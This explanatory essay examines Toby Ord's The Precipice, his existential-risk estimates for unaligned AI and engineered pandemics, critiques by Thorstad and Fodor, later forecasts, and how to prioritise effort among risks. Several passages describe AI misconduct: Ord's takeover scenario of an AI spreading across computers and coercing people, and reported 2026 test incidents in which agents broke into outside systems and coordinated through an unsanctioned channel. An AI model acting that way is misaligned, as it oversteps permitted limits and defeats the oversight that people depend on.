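# Toby Ord's case in The Precipice for targeting AI and engineered pandemics

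## What does The Precipice argue, and what plan does it propose?

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord, describes the dangers that could permanently end humanity's future and what humanity should do first to avoid them. Ord worked for years on global health and poverty, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to try to do as much good as they can. He says he turned to the long-term future reluctantly. In the book he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Most of that risk comes from unaligned AI (highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests), at 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, UN Secretary-General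 António Guterres referred to the book extensively in *Our Common Agenda*, the plan for his second term.

### Existential catastrophe and the Precipice

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk as the chance of one. That potential includes every future humanity could ever bring about. Extinction would destroy it, as would an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation falls worldwide and never returns. The third form is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible state with no way back. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord gave the example of a small group that oppresses almost everyone else and makes its rule permanent with advanced surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering.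 For Ord, the catastrophe happens when escape becomes impossible.

The definition requires the loss to be permanent, so it excludes a new dark age that lasted a thousand years and then lifted, however dreadful. It also excludes a civilisation that remained free to change course but for millions of years never did. Ord calls that case a failure to achieve our potential, and leaves it out because there is no clear moment at which the loss occurs.

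For most of its two thousand centuries, humanity faced only natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Ord estimates at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He dates the era he calls the Precipice, in which humanity can destroy itself but lacks the wisdom to be safe, from the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He takes this diagnosis from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that we have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord illustrates it with the Soviet submarine B-59, which an American warship was trying to force to the surface on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to fire on any of the flotilla's three other submarines, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's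 commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

### Three phases

Ord proposes a strategy for humanity as a whole, as if the species were one agent able to plan. Humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then hold a long reflection to work out what future is worth pursuing, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this is like putting out the fires in a house and installing sprinklers before deciding what to do with it. Security comes first because only the people alive during the Precipice can get humanity through it, while later generations can work out what the best future is.

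Ord says that reaching security involves both preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving it means getting through the dangers of the next few decades, for instance by working directly on the largest risks. We would then protect it by building the institutions, norms and habits of patience that keep risk low for good, including risks that nobody has yet foreseen.

A society that did only the first of these would still fail eventually. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If instead the risk shrank by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. Ord thinks this decline is easier to achieve than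 it looks, because an institution founded now can go on lowering risk for centuries and the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out.

### What removing a century's risk is worth

How much all this matters depends on what happens to the risk later, and a simple model of Ord's own makes the dependence plain. He presented it in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). Let each century of human existence have value *v*, let the chance of catastrophe be *r* in every century, and let a catastrophe end all value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

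*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With Ord's figure of 1 in 6, that comes to 5*v*. Now remove the whole of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. The first term becomes *v*, every later term loses one factor of 1 − *r*, and the total rises to *v*/*r*, or 6*v*. The gain is a single *v*, and it would be the same single *v* at any level of risk: with more risk there is more to remove, but the future it saves is shorter in exactly the same proportion. (Jim Holt, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 2021, starts from 6*v* because he counts the century in which the catastrophe strikes.)

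A century of human life is a great deal to save, but it is far less than the trillions of future lives usually cited in arguments for working on existential risk. Ord conceded in the interview that, on this model, the work is "important, but not overwhelmingly so".

The philosopher David Thorstad built an objection on that concession. People who think existential risk is very high often also think that reducing it has astronomical value, and they treat the first belief as support for the second. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that high risk undercuts the astronomical value, because a species in that much danger can expect only a short future. He tests several assumptions that might rescue the link. If the value of a century grows linearly with time, eliminating this century's risk gains 6*v* at Ord's level of risk. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 66*v*.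 Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of *v* when the risk is 20%. These gains are modest, but they depend on the assumption that value grows slowly. If a later century, with settlements around many stars, were worth a billion of ours, even a short expected future would hold enormous value.

On Thorstad's analysis, the link does hold if the danger is temporary. Under this assumption, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk stays high for some centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a very low level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century.

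| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the high-risk period has to be short, and the period after it has to be very safe. Ord's picture meets both conditions. If the risk is 1 in 6 per century for three centuries, and then only natural risk remains at 1 in 10,000 per century, removing this century's risk is worth about 1,158*v*, compared with 1*v* in the constant-risk model.

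Ord expects the Precipice to last a handful of centuries at most, partly because at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16%. But extinction would also end the period, so he needs a separate reason to expect that it will end in safety. His reason is moral change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the arguments for protecting the future are strong but have barely been heard, and that concern for the environment and for animals went from marginal to ordinary within a generation. He adds that humanity can now build global institutions, which it could not do five centuries ago. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, replied that factory farming and climate change have both got worse even as more people came to care about them. Ord granted that people may accept the argument without acting on it, and claimed only that the change is plausible.

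Ord hopes that humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad sees no account of how they would cut risk by the factor of thousands that the argument needs. Even if unity merged every country into one actor, that actor would have only twenty times as much at stake as a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as much as India or China, which each have more than 15%. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the perilous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

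His criticism shows that the hypothesis lacks a good argument, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is very improbable, and Ord's case doesn't require full belief in it. Robert Wiblin argued in the interview that if we spread our credence over futures in which risk rises, stays level or falls, the futures in which it falls dominate the expected value, because humanity has a long future only in those. Ord agreed that this could well be right, though he does not rest the book on it. In the example above, even a one-in-ten credence that the perils are temporary would make removing this century's risk worth more than 100*v*. The objection seriously weakens any argument that goes straight from "the risk is high" to "nothing matters more". Against Ord, it mostly shifts the dispute to how much credence we should give to a safe future.

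Holt has the opposite worry, that the model would justify too much sacrifice. If humanity halved its risk in every century, the expected value of its future would double. If it gave up every dangerous technology and faced only natural risk, that value would grow to 10,000*v*, and almost any sacrifice today would seem worth making. Holt takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. Ord rejects giving up those technologies because he thinks humanity needs further technology to flourish, but this does not settle how much people today owe future generations.

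### The long reflection

The idea of a long reflection predates the book. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, described it in 2018 interviews, and MichaelA (2020) collected his remarks in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill argued that it would be rash to spread present values across the galaxy, because people today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as that of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. He imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years, or on another occasion a million years, debating what is of value.

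Ord's version is shorter and less monastic. He guesses that it would take centuries or more, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue, and he compares it to the Renaissance. The aim is a final answer about which future would be best. If moral questions have no true answer, the aim is the view people would converge on under ideal reflection. If they would not converge, it is "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives", as quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). In an endnote, Ord considers a deal that would divide the galaxies among different worldviews. Humanity can act before the reflection is finished, but it needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each step that it might be unable to undo. Until then, it should keep its options open. Even deliberate extinction might remain an option, though it would require a very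 large majority.

Advanced AI poses two problems for this plan. First, an AI that shared human values and greatly exceeded human intelligence might answer in days the questions for which Ord allows centuries. Second, its builders would have to choose some values for it before the reflection had begun, and Ord thinks it about as likely as not that AI overtakes humanity this century. MacAskill responds to the first problem by arguing that telling AI systems to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the judgement and handed it over gradually, if at all. AI could still shorten the reflection considerably under this approach. Ord comes closest to addressing the second problem in his book when he concedes that some ethical questions may be too urgent to wait for existential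 security, and that people should explore them while working to reach it. The choice of values for a powerful AI seems to be one of those questions.

The difficulty is wider than AI. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* reports an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson that removing nearly all existential risk would require large and irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the very decisions humanity was supposed to reflect on. Ord sees the tension and suggests fixing only a few things, above all a commitment to avoid catastrophe, and making even that very hard to overturn rather than impossible, as constitutions do. This rule is sensible, but it makes the boundary between his first two phases much less clear.

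Competition is another problem, because someone who settles distant stars while everyone else deliberates may end up owning them. When Wiblin and colleagues asked what was most likely to prevent the reflection, and suggested market competition and intractable disagreement, Ord said that both worried him. His answer to disagreement was that the reflection need only reach the best compromise available. He also pointed out that philosophers and writers already discuss ideal futures fairly calmly, because nobody can yet impose one, and he expected this to last for a while. He accepted that people may fight over the question once they can act on the answer. None of this would stop a state or company that preferred to move first. One reader feared that only a totalitarian world government could hold everyone back. MichaelA admitted in reply that nobody has a detailed solution, but argued that a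 humanity which had reached existential security would probably have found one along the way, since it would have had to prevent dangerous unilateral acts. This is reasonable, but it means that the first phase has to deliver much more than protection from pandemics and rogue AI.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill has since questioned the order of priorities. MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, is a series of essays from the research group Forethought, some written with Fin Moorhouse. It separates Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80%, and a surviving civilisation can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would add 2 percentage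 points, while making the surviving futures as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 72. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views.

MacAskill worries largely about a slow failure that Ord's definition leaves out, in which a free and prosperous civilisation never comes close to the best future it could achieve. In 2020 Ord was content to leave that problem to the long reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the right answer by default, and MacAskill argues that near-term decisions about who controls advanced AI and who may claim resources in space could permanently shape the outcome. He treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what it looks like.

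People may not be able to do much about it now. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark of priority". A 36-fold advantage in potential gain matters little if the work achieves nothing, and people could at least recognise success in preventing a pandemic.

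## Where do the figures of 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 come from, and how have they held up?

Both figures come from Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, where Ord gives his best estimate of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
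| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-caused risks** | **1 in 6** |
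| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The four largest rows give 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98, or about 0.82, and the smaller rows barely change it. That leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, which Ord rounds to 1 in 6. AI and engineered pandemics alone would give 13%. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural risks together add about a third of a percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the 18% comes from the two vaguest rows, the unforeseen risks and the "other" ones, which together are larger than the risk from engineered pandemics.

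Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he kept these numbers apart from the scientific figures in the book, such as the odds of a large asteroid strike, and that a reader who followed all his arguments need not arrive at them. He included them because a "serious" risk could mean one in a million or one in ten, and he thought it almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing. In his caption, he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI might be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Even that range seemed overconfident to Michael Aird, who argued in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that an estimate on a subject like this could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

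The estimates also take into account how people will probably respond to the dangers. If the world went on mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He halves it because he expects near misses and increasingly powerful technology to make people take the dangers more seriously. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020, Ord said that humanity could raise its chance of getting through the century to 99% if it handled the risks very well. A safe century therefore wouldn't easily prove him wrong, because it could mean either that the danger was always small or that the warnings worked.

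### The 1 in 10 for AI

Ord gets the 1 in 10 figure for AI by multiplying two estimates. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do.

The even odds follow the surveys. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the typical AI researcher and the general public both put the chance at about 50%, and that anyone with a wildly different number should explain why. But researchers' answers depend on how the question is worded. In the survey he cites in the book, researchers gave on average a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. For those asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2138, beyond Ord's hundred years.

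The 20% depends more on judgement. Humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet's future because of our intelligence and our ability to learn from one another and work together. Something that surpassed us in these abilities would take away that advantage, and the people trying to align AI with human values find the problem extremely hard. Ord thinks a reasonable person might start with an estimate anywhere between 5% and 95% for the chance of losing control. He rejects the view that the chance is close to zero until somebody proves otherwise, because he regards this as a rule for scientific debates and a poor guide to what is likely.

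When Koehler raised the objection that nobody would switch on a machine that was obviously so dangerous, Ord gave two replies. The first was that governments built nuclear arsenals even though, and partly because, they threatened mutual destruction. The second was that the evidence about AI will probably stay ambiguous, so some developers will think the risk is 50% and others 2%, and the ones who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead.

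An AI wouldn't need robots to take over. Ord imagines a system that spreads across millions of unsecured computers and pays, threatens or tricks people into acting for it, until it is as powerful as a state. He doesn't claim it would then kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing available to it. But if people survived only to serve the AI's purposes, humanity would still have lost its potential.

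It is unclear what else the row covers. Ord also discusses a slow slide into a world run by AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he never says whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher. Ord attaches little importance to the exact number. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk at 2% would not really be far from his view and should respond in much the same way.

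### The 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics

Ord estimates that an engineered pandemic is over 300 times more likely than a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe. For natural pandemics he can appeal to history, since humanity probably wouldn't have survived this long if disease and other natural causes posed much risk of extinction. Crowding and air travel now expose us more to disease, but medicine and quarantine protect us better, and he guesses that these changes roughly balance.

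This record is a poor guide to pathogens that people design. A germ that kills its host quickly usually spreads less, so natural selection doesn't favour maximum deadliness, but a weapon-maker can aim for it directly.

Ord discusses three routes to such a pathogen. The first is an accident in research. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals, working in a laboratory below the highest safety level. Pathogens have escaped even from laboratories at the highest level. Foot-and-mouth disease did so twice within weeks in Britain in 2007. Yet Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such research accounts for little of his estimate, because an enhanced virus is still too much like its wild relatives to kill everyone.

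Ord worries more about states. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly made 20 tons of smallpox, and its accidents killed civilians. The treaty that bans such weapons had four staff when he wrote the book. He also fears that the techniques are becoming easy to use. University students reproduced both CRISPR gene editing and gene drives, which push a modified gene through a wild population, within about two years of their invention. He argued on the podcast that as millions of people gain such abilities, they may become available to someone like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, or to a government that wants a weapon for blackmail.

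### Fodor and Thorstad

The figure of 1 in 30 can't be calculated from any of this. James Fodor, who reviewed the book critically in 2020, tried to calculate the risks by listing the steps a catastrophe would require and multiplying their probabilities. For a pandemic to cause extinction, a sufficiently deadly pathogen must be biologically possible (1%), someone must become able to make it this century (10%), someone must make and release it (20%), public health measures must fail in every major country (10%), and medicine must fail to respond in time (10%). The product is 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure. For AI, Fodor accepted the even odds that people will build it, then gave 10% each to its gaining the power to take over, having a reason to, and keeping control for good. The product is 0.05%, or 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Aird (2020) lists both results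 in a database of published risk estimates, along with Fodor's warning that nobody should take them very seriously.

The warning is apt, because small changes to the probabilities in a chain like this multiply. If each of the five pandemic steps has an even chance, the product is 1 in 32, almost exactly Ord's figure. The steps also depend on one another, since anyone able to design such a pathogen would probably design it to get past quarantines and vaccines. Will Bradshaw, who works on biosecurity, objected to Fodor that what evolution produces doesn't limit what is physically possible, and that states have built indiscriminate biological weapons. He added that specialists often can't explain their disagreements in public without helping an attacker. This may partly explain why the published case for high risk is thin, but outsiders can hardly give much weight to evidence they never see.

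Fodor's estimate is also narrower than Ord's, as Aird noted. It covers only extinction, which on his assumptions means that fewer than about 7,000 people survive, while Ord's covers every existential catastrophe. This difference explains little of the 17,000-fold gap between them. Ord is optimistic that civilisation would recover from a collapse, since it has arisen independently at least five times, and he has said that allowing for indirect routes to catastrophe roughly doubled his estimates for a number of risks.

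On AI, Ord and Fodor disagree only about what happens once it exists. Ord puts the chance of catastrophe at that point at 20%, and Fodor puts it at 0.1%. Fodor argued that dictators rose by winning loyalty and capturing institutions, which takes more than intelligence. He also argued that Ord assumed a machine that maximises a reward, whereas an AI might settle for good enough, as humans often do, or its goals might change after it took over. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that future AI could have whatever abilities let people gain power, and that many AI systems might take over together where one could not. He gave an 80% chance that such AI arrives, a 10% chance that AI systems then both want power and manage to seize it, and a 99% chance that they keep it. Multiplied together, these give about 8%, close to Ord's 1 in 10.

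The sharpest criticism of the 1 in 30 figure is that Ord never argues for it. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) found that the book's discussion of biology consists mostly of facts that sceptical experts already accept. The worst outcome modelled in a thousand-page report that the US government commissioned in 2014 on research like Fouchier's was 80 million deaths, which would not end civilisation. One specialist concluded that twenty years of Soviet work had not produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim. Thorstad also disputes that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity.

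One reader replied that Ord is worried about what amateurs will be able to do in, for example, 2085, and that there can be no data on that yet. This is fair, and it explains why past weapons programmes cannot settle the question, but it does not justify the figure of 1 in 30. Ord gives good reasons to think that engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than natural ones, but those reasons would support a figure of 1 in 300 equally well. Fodor's estimate of 2 in a million is no better supported.

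### Other forecasts

Ord's numbers were not unusual among people who study these risks. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimates were 19% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, 5% from superintelligent AI and 2% from an engineered pandemic. Aird cautions that such estimates are not independent, since many of the people who make them have read each other's work and talked to one another.

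Forecasters from outside the field have usually given lower estimates than Ord. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both groups' medians appear below.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% |
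| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% |
| Fodor, 2020: same period (extinction only for pandemics) | 0.05% | 0.0002% |
| Specialists, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |

*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combined predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus with some guesses. AI came out about as important as in Ord's figures, and synthetic biology about a third as important.

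The low figures for AI have held up less well than those for biology. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and one did. People can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its danger, but a low risk estimate that relied on slow progress no longer has that support.

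By October 2026 some people put the risk from AI far higher than Ord had. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, wrote that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years "is not an extreme position". Ord's 1 in 10 covers a whole century and includes existential catastrophes other than extinction. Gowers himself was too uncertain to argue for any figure.

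### Ord's revisions

Ord reassessed the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), a talk he gave four years after the book came out. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The world had moved away from the worst emissions pathway, and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme outcomes less likely. Meanwhile, Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

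Ord saw no clear overall rise or fall in the risk from pandemics. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also expected language models to make biological weapons easier to build, unless developers removed the models' ability to help.

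The picture for AI was also mixed, as companies were racing harder but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord gave no new numbers for any of the four risks, because he had rounded the old ones coarsely and none of the risks had changed much.

His most reassuring point was that the AI that had emerged differed from the kind in his scenario. In 2020 the leading systems learned to win games, and Ord's scenario assumed an agent of that type, pursuing its goal against all resistance. He had told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried if advanced AI turned out not to be like an agent and nobody could or would make it into one. Language models, he said in 2024, "are not (inherently) agents". They had also been trained on so much human writing that the remaining difficulty was "making them care" about human values, rather than teaching them what those values were.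 And because they learned from human text, he thought they might level off near human ability.

### AI agents in 2026

Ord also said in the same talk that people would probably be able to build powerful agents out of language models, and they since have. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Metacast's summary of a November 2025 interview, reports that he described models that seek goals and sometimes scheme because of how developers now train them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they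 were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, and they discounted the signs that their surroundings were real.

So the reassurance that Ord drew from the form of the technology has mostly gone. The incidents are weaker evidence about the second part of his estimate, the 20% chance of losing control. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The agents in these incidents overstepped limits in pursuit of a task, which is the failure to care that Ord described, but they were not trying to take control from humanity.

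The hope of a plateau also looks weaker. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord called an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. He gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He also favoured a moratorium on superintelligence.

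That date fits poorly with the original 1 in 10. If there is a 50% chance of such AI by 2038, the chance by 2120 must be well above the 50% Ord used in 2020. If it is 90%, and the chance of losing control is still 20%, the risk would be 18%. To keep the risk at 10%, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11%. Better governance, or AI whose reasoning people can read, might justify a reduction of that size. The calculation is not Ord's, but it shows that keeping the old figure now requires more optimism about control than it did in 2020.

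### AI and biology in 2026

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming so far. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory, some of whom had help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the idea that a chatbot could already turn an amateur into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about what AI might do for trained scientists in a state programme.

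Developers are more cautious about their latest systems. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel types. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The higher threshold matters more for Ord's estimate, because he thinks pathogens close to those found in nature are very unlikely to kill everyone.

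## Why work on particular dangers and not on general improvement?

Ord uses his estimates to work out where an extra dollar, or an extra person's career, would reduce existential risk the most. He compares problems on three measures. Importance is the value of solving the problem, and for an existential risk he usually takes this to be its contribution to total risk. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given increase in effort, such as 1%, would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases that effort, so it is higher where people spend less. Multiplying the three gives the good that the extra dollar would do. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he also considers the opportunity at hand and the person's skills, because some opportunities are a hundred times better than others.

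### Dividing effort among the risks

Ord first asks how humanity as a whole should divide its resources among risks. He applies what he calls the principle of proportionality, under which each risk should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. He thinks individuals and groups should then try to move the world's actual spending towards this ideal division, and that most will do best by choosing a single risk.

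If the world divided 100 units of effort in proportion to Ord's risk estimates for unaligned AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3.3%) and nuclear war (0.1%), AI would get about 74 units, pandemics 25 and nuclear war 1.

This rule follows if every doubling of effort on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The gain from one more unit of effort is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the effort already spent on it. When AI has 74 units of effort, pandemics 25 and nuclear war 1, this ratio is the same for all three, and moving a unit from one to another gains nothing. If the three received equal effort, one more unit spent on AI would do a hundred times as much good as one spent on nuclear war.

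In 2022 four critics spent seven weeks on chapter 6 as part of an exercise in which effective altruists challenge their own key texts. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* objects that Ord gives no way to measure tractability. He spends much of the book estimating the size of the risks and hardly any of it on how easily people could reduce them. The critics suspected that tractability varies widely between risks. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers disagree even about how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

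In the example, if AI risk is half as tractable as pandemics or nuclear war, its share falls to 59 units and the share for pandemics rises to 40. If it is a tenth as tractable, the shares are 23 for AI and 75 for pandemics. The share for nuclear war is no more than about 2 units in either case. Ord's case for putting AI and pandemics at the top is therefore fairly secure, but the order between them depends on their relative tractability, which he doesn't estimate.

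Ord also favours working on risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. People can leave a distant risk until they know more about it, and for such risks he prefers research and training to direct work. A sudden risk gives society little time to react. A sharp one isn't preceded by smaller disasters that would frighten people into acting. Pandemics are less sharp than an AI takeover because smaller ones can serve as warnings. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were, however, a warning of sorts about AI.

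The critics saw no principled way to combine these considerations. One person might choose AI because it is the largest risk and a sharp one, while another might choose nuclear war because it could happen tomorrow and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, so the second person's reasons would have to be very strong. His estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so judgements about timing could easily reverse their order.

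### Risk factors and security factors

A list of separate dangers leaves out conditions that make several of them worse, which Ord calls risk factors. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from each disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. He guesses that a tenth of existential risk, or 1 in 60, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century. That is half his estimate for engineered pandemics and about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war itself.

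Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tensions between China and America, even though asteroids pose far less risk. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he gave mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible risk factor, because governments that could not support their citizens might turn to radical policies and new ideologies. Security factors lower the risk. Ord's examples include education, strong institutions and peace between great powers.

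How much a risk factor adds to total existential risk depends largely on which risks it makes worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times more likely. Since Ord puts that pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000, this would add less than 1 in 20,000 to the total. But if the strain of ordinary climate change on governments raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add more than a percentage point. Ord roughly guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, compared with 0.1% as a direct risk.

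Ord still called the concept of a security factor "a dangerous observation". Almost any good cause is a security factor to some degree, so people could persuade themselves that the work they already wanted to do was work on existential risk. They would then join crowded fields where one more person changes very little.

### The altruist of 1500

Someone might accept the whole list of dangers and still think that general improvement is the best defence against them. The philosopher Nick Beckstead called such work "broad", because its benefits spread in many unforeseeable ways, and contrasted it with "targeted" work, which aims at a specific effect. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes three versions of a historical argument for broad work.

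In Beckstead's version, a man in 1500 reads a novel that describes a telephone and decides to help future people communicate over long distances. Any designs he drafted would be useless, so he would do better to become a teacher or defend science against political and religious threats, and leave the telephone to people who knew more. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology. This altruist would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that an Englishman who worried about human extinction in 1500 would have studied the Devil and the Apocalypse. Such a man could still have made a small but real contribution through work, investment or scientific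 discovery, since growth eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

Ord replies that, unlike the man in 1500, we can name and study the technologies behind most of today's existential risk, which have been developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. The man could also safely leave telephones to later generations, but if an existential catastrophe is only decades away, there may be no later generation able to deal with it.

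This is a good answer for known dangers, but Ord's table also includes unforeseen risks, at 1 in 30. If we add these to the earlier example, AI gets about 60 units, pandemics 20, unforeseen risks 20 and nuclear war less than 1. Nobody can target a danger they haven't thought of, so the historical argument still holds for about a fifth of the effort.

Ord's second reply is that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. He argues that people can reasonably disagree about which is more effective overall and still agree that the next dollar should go to targeted work.

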